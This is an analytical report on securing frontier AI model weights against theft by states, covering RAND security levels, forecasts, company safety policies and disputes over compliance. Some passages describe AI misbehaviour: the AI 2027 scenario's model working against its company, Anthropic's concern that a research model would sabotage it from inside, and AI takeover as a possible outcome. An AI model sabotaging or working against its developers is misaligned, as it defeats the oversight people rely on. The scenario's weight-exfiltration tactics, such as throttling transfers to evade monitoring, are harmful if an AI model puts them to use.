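| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 times | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 times | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 times | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 5 times | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 25 times | 200 | 1 |
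| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 times | 100 | 0 |

Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean puts level 5 for insights in 2028 instead of December 2027.

The starting values are his estimates for real companies. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3. He thought insights were much easier to steal, perhaps requiring only a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. The share of employees leaking secrets starts at 0.5 percent, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

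Dean drew partly on polls at two workshops on AI security. At the larger one, in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would implement SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Only 6 thought SL5 would take less than six months even if the government made AI security its top defense priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. At the second workshop, in January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5 percent chance that one of the largest computing clusters would meet SL5 before 2028. Both groups were small and had chosen to attend events on this threat, so the polls don't show what security professionals in general believe.

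In the story, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026. About 5 percent of its staff work on security, but the company mostly blocks them from introducing rules that would slow research. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights of the current model, Agent-1, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its defenses. The Chinese therefore have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model.

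By January 2027, Agent-2 is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress three times as fast. Apart from several spies, only 200 employees and 50 government officials know what it can do. China has coerced many of the spies through their relatives at home. In February, the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract, but they come too late to prevent a theft. China uses an insider's administrator account to get into the servers. The attackers exploit a weakness in the chips to extract encryption keys, which defeats OpenBrain's confidential computing. Within two hours, they copy all the model's weights from some 25 servers, in pieces of about 100 gigabytes. They keep each server's transfer rate below a gigabyte per second to avoid a large jump in the data center's traffic.

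In AI 2027, an AI that monitors traffic notices an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House, but nobody can get the weights back. OpenBrain already has this monitoring, which is an SL4 measure, but it does not limit how much data can leave the building. RAND's example of an SL4 egress limit is 5 percent of the weights per year, which would have capped the loss from a 3-terabyte model at 150 gigabytes in 2027.

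Afterward, the government sends military and intelligence staff to help protect the weights, and by May officials are satisfied with the result, but algorithmic insights continue to leak. OpenBrain's researchers still work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and live with employees of other AI companies. Security clearance checks remove some people but miss one spy, whom the government catches only in August by wiretapping employees. By then China knows the design of Agent-3, though it never stole the model's weights.

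The scene is an invented example of how a company could detect a theft and still lose everything, because copying can take less time than responding. It doesn't show that such a theft is likely.

### Where the plans agree and differ

| Plan | Asset | Level | Triggering capability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Weights and insights | SL4 or higher | AI can replace a top researcher | 2027 |
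| *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | Weights | SL5 | AI that could cause a catastrophe | None given |
| Clymer | Weights first | No number; resist the most capable states | Weights become a prize for states | Eventually; AI better than top experts by early 2028 |
| Comment on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* | Weights, soon afterward insights | SL5 | AI research ten times faster | The post's range is mid-2026 to late 2029 |
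| Dean (forecast) | Weights | 4, then 5 | Research 25, then 1,000 times faster | August, then December 2027 |
| Dean (forecast) | Insights | 3, then 5 | Research 25, then 1,000 times faster | August, then December 2027 |

Most of these writers linked the need for security to AI that does AI research, and none thought the companies were close to stopping a determined state. They also expected governments to help reach the highest level. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not working independently. Hobbhahn thanked Clymer for comments, his Apollo colleague thanked Hobbhahn, and Hobbhahn took his timeline largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*. Nearly all of them relied on RAND's security levels. They also shared the assumption that theft is a main way for rivals to catch up. One of Hobbhahn's readers questioned this, pointing out that nine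 weeks after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek had released a roughly comparable model, probably without stealing any weights.

People chose SL4 or SL5 partly because they had different ideas of what a plan is for. Hobbhahn asked for the minimum security a company should have within two or three years, while Brass and the commenter who wanted SL5 asked what would stop China from taking the model. This difference matters in the *AI 2027* forecast, where OpenBrain's research becomes ten times faster in June 2027 while its weights are protected at about level 4, below the commenter's target. When OpenBrain gets an AI better than any human researcher in August, its weights meet Hobbhahn's minimum, but its insights are protected only at level 3.

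The plans also disagree about when insights need protection. Hobbhahn wanted them secured at the same time as the weights, whereas the SL5 commenter would accept a short delay and Clymer gave them lower priority. But if AI research becomes ten times faster, a month of leaked insights could contain most of a year's progress at the old speed, so a company that delays protecting them would have much more to lose by the time it starts.

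## Does near-term AGI require protection against states?

Most of the people who called for SL4 or SL5 in early 2025 took it for granted that a company close to AGI must keep its models away from foreign states. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gave the reason in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research is so valuable that a leading state will make stealing it a top priority.
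2. A state that steals it catches up, so the developer loses its lead.
3. A developer without a lead cannot slow down to make its next systems safe, because a less careful rival would overtake it. The thief can also run the stolen copies without safeguards.
4. The developer therefore needs protection against top-priority state operations, which is RAND's SL5, before it has such an AI.

The argument is about AI that automates research, which could arrive before AGI.

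### Would a state make the theft a top priority?

China has stolen expensive technology before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. The more an AI contributes to research, the more a rival gains by stealing it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and China could speed up its own research by nearly as much by stealing the weights.

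However, a state may soon be able to get a similar model without stealing anything. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. A standard state operation on RAND's scale takes a year, so by the time spies who started from nothing delivered a model, their own country's companies might already have a better one.

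This is a good reason not to spend heavily on guarding most released models, but it is weaker for AI that automates research. A company may keep such an AI to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, so comparisons of released models would understate its lead. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats unreleased models as the real target. A lead of several months also matters more when research is faster. At ten times the old speed, nine months would produce seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. Dean expects a lead in this kind of AI to compound, because the company with the better research AI also builds the next one sooner.

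### How much of the lead would a theft remove?

A stolen AI that can do research is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips to run many copies of it and carry out their experiments. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American methods, but Russia has no major AGI project that could use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but still gave the United States the advantage because it owned far more chips and better ones.

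Recent estimates support this. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

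The gap won't close quickly if China has to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Export rules could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

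The 7 percent figure compares only two sites, though, and a thief could have a much larger share of a developer's computing power. A state can pool many data centers and doesn't need to serve the developer's customers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Those figures cover data centers of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI chips, but they show that Horinger is a small part of China's capacity. The state also has to compete with only one company, not the whole United States. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. If China pooled all of it and the leading developer had 20 percent of the world's total, China would have 60 percent as much as that developer.

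An example with invented numbers shows why this share matters. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival and has an AI that does most of its research. Its next goal, an AI that beats top experts at everything, would take six months at full speed. If nobody steals anything, the rival will reach that goal nine months after the developer could have, so the developer can spend up to nine months on safety and still get there first.

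Now suppose the rival steals the AI and has it running the same day, and that research speed is proportional to computing power. If the developer needs six months to reach the goal, a rival with half as much computing power needs 12, so the developer can delay by only six months without losing its lead. In general, if the developer needs *T* months and the rival has *s* times as much computing power, the remaining lead is *T* × (1/*s* − 1) months. The lead cannot exceed the original nine months, because the rival can always ignore the stolen model and continue its own research.

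| Thief's share of the developer's computing power | Lead left if the goal is 6 months away | Lead left if the goal is 1 month away |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 75% | 2 months | 10 days |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 month |
| 25% | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 7% | 9 months | 9 months |

If a developer has a nine-month lead and is six months from its goal, a thief with 40 percent or less of its computing power gains nothing from the theft. If AI makes research six times faster, the remaining work takes the developer one month, and a thief with a quarter of its computing power cuts the lead to three months. A thief's shortage of chips therefore protects the developer less as research speeds up.

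The table probably overstates the developer's lead, because a company with four times as many chips rarely does research four times as fast. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, that company is only twice as fast, and a thief with 7 percent of the developer's chips works at about 26 percent of the developer's speed. The lead then falls from nine months to less than three if the goal is one month away, but remains intact if the goal is six months away. However, the thief would need time to get the stolen system working well, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, and each month of delay would restore a month of the developer's lead, up to the original nine.

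A theft would not necessarily wipe out a developer's lead. A thief with few chips might gain almost nothing from stealing an early research AI but a great deal from stealing one shortly before the developer reaches its goal.

### Would the developer use its lead for safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that a lead over China might matter for safety. He hoped the United States could "spend" part of it on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before building truly powerful AI. He thought a lead of one or two years might decide whether interpretability worked in time, and that any slowdown would be "essentially impossible" if China reached that point simultaneously. Amodei was arguing for limits on chip exports, but a theft could also shrink the lead.

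AI safety researchers have made more detailed plans for using a lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a leading company that uses two to nine months for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a later, similar plan. The company improves its AI until the AI could do both AI research and safety research in place of people. It then stops making the AI more capable, uses most of its lead to check and improve the AI's trustworthiness, and hands the research over to it. Some of the lead must remain so that the AI doesn't have to rush either. The plan's designers still think that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months may not be enough.

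A company might also use its lead to get further ahead. Amodei himself was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, given how much money AI can make. The designers of the plan above also expect that companies will in practice push on too quickly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks to stop using the company's newest AI after finding signs that it is working against the company. Executives object that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. An American competitor could put the same pressure on them, so even perfect security against China would not remove it.

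Stein-Perlman's version of the argument survives this objection because he claims only that it is much easier to imagine developers putting safety first if rivals cannot immediately steal their models. Security gives a company the option of slowing down, but the value of that option depends on whether the company, its domestic competitors and its government would ever use it.

Poor security could even reduce the downside of slowing down if Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods. China would then slow down whenever American companies coordinated to do so. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes an early slowdown under these conditions as having basically no downside. But this holds only while China cannot make much progress alone, and stealing an AI that does research might change that.

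The danger that stolen copies will run without safeguards depends much less on any race. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3-mini reliably refuses to help terrorists while OpenBrain runs it, but officials fear that terrorists with the weights might destroy civilization. A state would have reasons to guard a stolen copy, but Stein-Perlman points out that the state might sell it, publish it or store it carelessly. Running a few copies takes far fewer chips than competing in AI research, so a shortage of chips offers little protection against this danger.

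### What strict security would cost

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage takes seriously the view that protection against states would slow AI research too much to be worthwhile. For example, companies depend on many foreign researchers, so they cannot require security clearances for everyone. Brundage thinks no company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months, and that none could accept measures that slowed it by, say, 50 percent or drove its researchers to a competitor.

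In the example above, halving the developer's research speed could reduce its lead more than some thefts would. With the goal six months away, the developer would need 12 months instead, and its lead would shrink from nine months to three. A theft by a rival with half its computing power would leave a lead of six months. With the goal one month away, the same slowdown would reduce the lead by only one month, while the theft would reduce it by eight. Strict security is therefore much more worthwhile once AI has greatly accelerated research. The 50 percent slowdown is Brundage's hypothetical figure, and he thinks most individual measures would slow research far less.

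Brundage thinks people can use a model through something like RAND's hardened interfaces, without direct access to its weights, so he isn't a "security doomer". He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing these tools. The interfaces would help less with safety research that examines a model's inner workings, because such research often needs full access.

Others worry that a well-guarded AI would give too much power to whoever owns it. In *AI 2027*, the White House fears that OpenBrain's aims will diverge from those of the United States. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set its rules, but even then a single company could hold a monopoly. Better security might also speed up the race. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if nobody can steal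 the winner's model, winning becomes more valuable and losing becomes worse. The post describes this effect as plausible rather than likely, and does not conclude that better security would do more harm than good.

Theft would be a poor remedy for a monopoly, because it would give the AI to the state with the best spies and impose no conditions on its use. A government could instead supervise the company, or require it to share access, without letting anyone copy the weights. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a larger change, with the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the plan would make research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up, while inspectors track chips and monitor data centers. The agreement would provide extra time for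 safety work, which otherwise may come only from one company's lead.

### Three different claims about timing

People who call for strong security sometimes conflate three claims: that companies need SL5 now, that they will need it when AI automates research, and that they must start working on it now.

The case for SL5 now is the weakest. War on the Rocks (2025) warned, correctly, that every day without serious security leaves critical AI research open to theft, but this does not show that companies need the highest level today. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of August 2025, because the main danger was that criminals would steal and publish the weights. He said real assurance would take SL5, but even a safety-focused company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would then overtake it. His judgment about SL3 is now more than a year old,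 and models that already speed up AI research are more attractive to thieves. But a company that adopted strict security would still lose a large part of a lead measured in months.

The case for SL5 is much stronger once AI automates research, though it depends on how many chips the thief has and whether the company would use its lead well. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Kolter said that AGI in the common sense of AI that replaces some human labor "can actually work on SL-3" (Kolter, 2025, *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*). He thought a theft would mainly hurt the developer's competitive position if people had reduced many of the other possible harms. He also considered weight theft only a small part of the problem, because a rival can copy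 much of a model by distillation.

Kolter's position is reasonable for an AI that does routine office work, but less convincing for one that does AI research, because a competitor who steals that AI can use it to build more dangerous systems. SL5 would not prevent distillation, but a company can withhold a research AI from outside customers so that outsiders have no answers to copy.

The claim that work must start now has the strongest support because it needs the fewest assumptions. It assumes only that research automation is reasonably likely within a few years and that the protections will take years to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He was not very concerned about the theft of GPT-4's weights, but thought that companies had to be able to protect an AGI's weights, perhaps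 by 2027. He thought the methods for building AGI needed protection immediately, because companies were already developing them.

A company can start now without imposing every SL5 rule on today's researchers. It can design isolated data centers, test special hardware and practice working without direct access to the weights while most of its staff carry on as before. Brundage treats which weights deserve protection as a separate question from whether to develop the technology to protect any of them. Starting too early wastes some money, but a company that starts too late has to either delay the AI or build something it cannot protect.

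## What company safety policies promised in 2025

AI companies had written their own policies on which models need protection and against whom. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, and eleven of these included measures to protect model weights.

Under most of the policies, a company defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to do a researcher's job, and decides in advance which safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. A security promise therefore depends as much on where the company sets the threshold as on which safeguards it requires.

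### Anthropic

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When the May 14 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect, all its models were still at ASL-2, which should stop most opportunistic attackers. The next step up, the ASL-3 Security Standard, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

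The standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It also covers state programs that attack many targets at once with known techniques. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks using zero-days.

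Anthropic required ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It excluded targeted state attacks from the standard because it expected its tests to confirm that such models would not make states much more dangerous. This is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons program has little use for advice aimed at beginners, but less plausible for a model that can do research.

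To meet the standard, Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or related work, independent audits, and regular attempts by outside experts to break in. If a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready, the company promised stopgaps, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the protections were in place.

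The May version widened the exception for insiders. Previously, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It now excluded anyone working for a state, and every insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic calls people with such access "sophisticated insiders," although the definition depends on access, not skill. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

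Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, it argued that a disaster would probably require many people to access an unguarded model, and that they would more likely do so by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than by stealing it. The few employees able to steal the model would add little to that risk. For automated research, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

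Critics on LessWrong objected that Anthropic had not said how many employees the exception covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees may not be able to stop criminals either. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not meet the old one, though it might have done so with temporary measures.

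ASL-3 also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models that speed up research substantially. Because of the exception, Anthropic's standard protects less against insiders than RAND's SL3 does, even if it matches SL3 against criminals.

The next level, ASL-4, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries." Anthropic required at least ASL-4 for an AI that dramatically accelerates progress. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, more computing power and better methods together had the same effect on the best models each year as a 35-fold increase in computing power alone. An AI would cross the threshold if two years of such progress happened in one, roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35²). Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that substantially helps moderately resourced states develop weapons.

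Anthropic did not list any ASL-4 security measures or say whether "state-level adversaries" includes a state's top-priority operations. Defending against those operations separates SL5 from SL4. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that crossed the threshold. It could keep that promise and still have its defenses ready too late, because describing a defense against states takes much less time than building one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

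### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised on April 15, 2025, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each area.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. For any High model, OpenAI promised to limit people's access to what their jobs require, encrypt data, separate its networks and keep security staff on call around the clock. Several people would have to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check the controls regularly, and OpenAI would publish summaries of the findings.

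These are sensible practices, but OpenAI did not name the attackers they should stop or limit how many people may access the weights. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, nobody can evaluate a company's security level from principles like these. Approval by several people resembles an SL3 measure, while most of the other practices would fit SL2. A company could follow the whole list strictly or loosely.

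OpenAI defined Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI R&D and gave two signs of it, either of which is enough. The first is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The second is that the company makes an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, about 4 weeks instead of 20, and keeps up that pace for several months. This second sign requires a fivefold speed-up, whereas a doubling was enough to trigger Anthropic's ASL-4.

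OpenAI did not say what security a Critical model needs, but it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. As written, this is the strictest clause in any of the three leading companies' policies, because it applies even to a model that OpenAI never releases. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, and no outsider had to agree. An internal group would advise whether the safeguards were good enough, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

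On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and said that it required stronger safeguards. Astra qualified because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, not because it had automated AI research.

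### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to use RAND's numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) first recommended a security level for each dangerous capability in February. The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contains these recommendations:

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
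| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2 | States may want it, but automated defense and social adaptation would limit the damage |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behavior enough to cause severe harm | 2 | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, but would lack the tools and workflows around the stolen one |
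| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach superhuman AI |

Level 4 is the highest level Google DeepMind recommended. It thought the danger from automated research justified "exceptional security" even if it substantially hindered innovation, but it did not recommend protection against a state's top-priority operations. Its reason for recommending only level 3 for models that merely accelerate research also has a weakness. Code is much smaller than weights, so a state that steals the weights may steal the surrounding tools in the same operation.

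The security levels are less binding than they look. Google DeepMind adopted the goals of RAND's levels but left itself free to choose the measures. It presented each level as a minimum for the whole field and said its own security might often be higher. But it could also accept less than the recommended security for a model if it judged the protection adequate for some other reason.

On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels," which prompt the company to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches a critical level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same revision raised the standard for misuse risks from level 2 to "2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Neither change raises the recommended security for a model that automates research.

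### Meta, xAI and the promises side by side

Meta and xAI also included weight security in their policies, but neither tied it to automated AI R&D. Meta's thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta considers a model's research ability only as a skill that might make the model more capable in those areas. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk.

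xAI relied more on test scores. Before deploying a model, it wanted the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. These tests measure how a model behaves while xAI runs it, which matters little once someone else has the weights and can retrain the model.

| Company | Most demanding security promise | Trigger | Nearest RAND level |
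|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-4: prevent theft by "state-level adversaries"; no measures listed | Two years of AI progress in one year | SL4, or SL5 if it includes top-priority operations |
| OpenAI | Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | AI better than human research scientists, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | None; the High standard is around SL2 |
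| Google DeepMind | Level 4, as a recommendation to the whole field | AI that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities | SL4 |
| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | AI that uniquely enables a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | None named |
| xAI | Protect the weights | None for AI research | None named |

No company clearly promised SL5 at any level of capability. Anthropic's trigger, a doubling of the rate of progress, would probably be met before a trigger set at a fivefold increase. But Anthropic had not yet said what security it would build once its trigger was met.

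### Stein-Perlman's critique

Stein-Perlman reviewed the three leading companies' policies in 2025 and concluded that the companies planned for only SL3 or SL4 when AI becomes powerful. He considered this very inadequate and expected the companies to fall short even of that.

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, and that its Critical thresholds were very high. He gave little weight to OpenAI's promise to publish audit summaries, because he thought it had ignored similar commitments before. Google DeepMind had named security levels but given no details to make them credible and no way to hold the company to them. Anthropic's promise to stop states sounded great to him, but without a plan it amounted to "trust us". Dario Amodei expected that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and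 Stein-Perlman saw no sign that Anthropic would be able to keep states out by then.

He wanted SL5 for AI that helps a company as much as making all its employees work ten times faster would. He thought this would speed up overall progress only about threefold. A company has to start working toward SL5 well before it needs it. From conversations with security specialists, he had the impression that getting there in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive. RAND's example timeline is five years.

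Stein-Perlman therefore wanted companies to prepare to implement SL5 quickly. He expected AI to do some of the security work before SL5 became necessary, so he thought people should focus on tasks that AI will not speed up much and tasks that must be done before AI can help. Constructing an isolated building might be an example of the first kind, since software cannot speed up pouring concrete.

He understood why the companies had not promised more. If only one company adopted SL5, it would fall behind its rivals, except perhaps in winning favor with the US government. It could not prove to them that it had adopted SL5, because outsiders cannot see a company's security, and each company would suspect the others of cutting corners. So he proposed that every company state what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors. When a company did less than that, it should admit it and loudly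 call for all developers to improve together. He expected honest companies to name SL5 for the tenfold stage.

Google DeepMind came closest to making the kind of statement Stein-Perlman wanted, because it published security recommendations for the whole field and said they would do little good unless everyone followed them. But it had already lowered some of the recommendations to avoid slowing innovation, so they do not show what it would choose without competition. The statement Stein-Perlman wanted would be easy for a company to make and would not make any model safer by itself. But it would give governments a target that the companies had endorsed, and make it harder for companies to present weaker security as sufficient.

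### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its policy in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which he posted in November 2025. His argument concerned the cloud companies that run Anthropic's model Claude for customers:

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
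2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of its weights must be in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of the companies could get to the machines. It could alter the access logs, for instance, or have a new copy of Claude start on a machine that it controlled.
4. Someone with unlimited physical access to a machine can usually copy what is in its memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on how to make this harder, and data centers did not yet do most of what it described.

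Habryka did not consider this reckless, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. He objected because he thought the written policy and Anthropic's practice should match. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, whose data centers he believed were less secure than the other two companies'.

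Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for them. He could not discuss particular partners. In a later message to Habryka, he said that the May exception for sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Given current AI capabilities, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think the scenario added much to that risk.

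Habryka and Karnofsky then argued over who counts as an insider. Habryka had taken "insider" to mean Anthropic's staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would fall under the exception. If it included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines, he thought the number would be 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking only of people with authorized access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. He did not know why the policy instead refers to access to "systems that process model weights."

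This answer weakened the defense that the scenario was out of scope. If the exception covers only people with authorized access, Anthropic has promised to stop a data center manager who lacks it. Karnofsky accepted this. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, but that he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security.

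Neither side proved its case. Habryka inferred the weakness from where Claude was available and from what data centers normally do, without knowing what Anthropic had arranged with its partners. Anthropic's employees offered assurances that nobody outside the company could check. The policy required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data center meet the standard, but not to publish the details. It also promised a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not of whether the protections worked. Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version, and that he had come to doubt whether such a policy should contain so much detail.

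### What happens if rivals do less

All three leading companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards if competitors did not match them. They reasoned that strictly protecting their own model adds little safety if an equally dangerous one is already poorly guarded elsewhere.

Anthropic could use its clause if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

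OpenAI set stricter conditions for lowering its safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that another company had developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and they remained more protective than the other company's. It would have to announce the change, and it would share information to show that its safeguards were still more protective.

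Google DeepMind's policy gave it the most freedom. It could treat its security as adequate if it matched what others applied to similar models, and it did not promise to announce such a decision. In the version Stein-Perlman examined, from before September 2025, the company said more directly that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

The reasoning behind the clauses works best for misuse by terrorists. If they can already get one model that explains how to make a weapon, a second one may not help them much. The reasoning works less well for AI research, because two models can both cross a threshold while one is far better than the other. A state that had stolen the weaker model would still gain a lot by stealing the stronger one. Under Anthropic's clause, a careless rival that had only just crossed the threshold could give the leading developer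 a reason to guard its better model less carefully.

OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must be stronger than a rival's prevents it from dropping them all, but the minimum depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If the rival protects its model weights at SL1, OpenAI could satisfy this rule at SL2.

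## What SL5 takes to build, and who would pay

In 2025, a company that wanted to go beyond these policies and reach SL5 had little to work from except RAND's preliminary lists. In March 2026, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first attempt to turn those lists into requirements.

### The SL5 standard

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, have led the task force since March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

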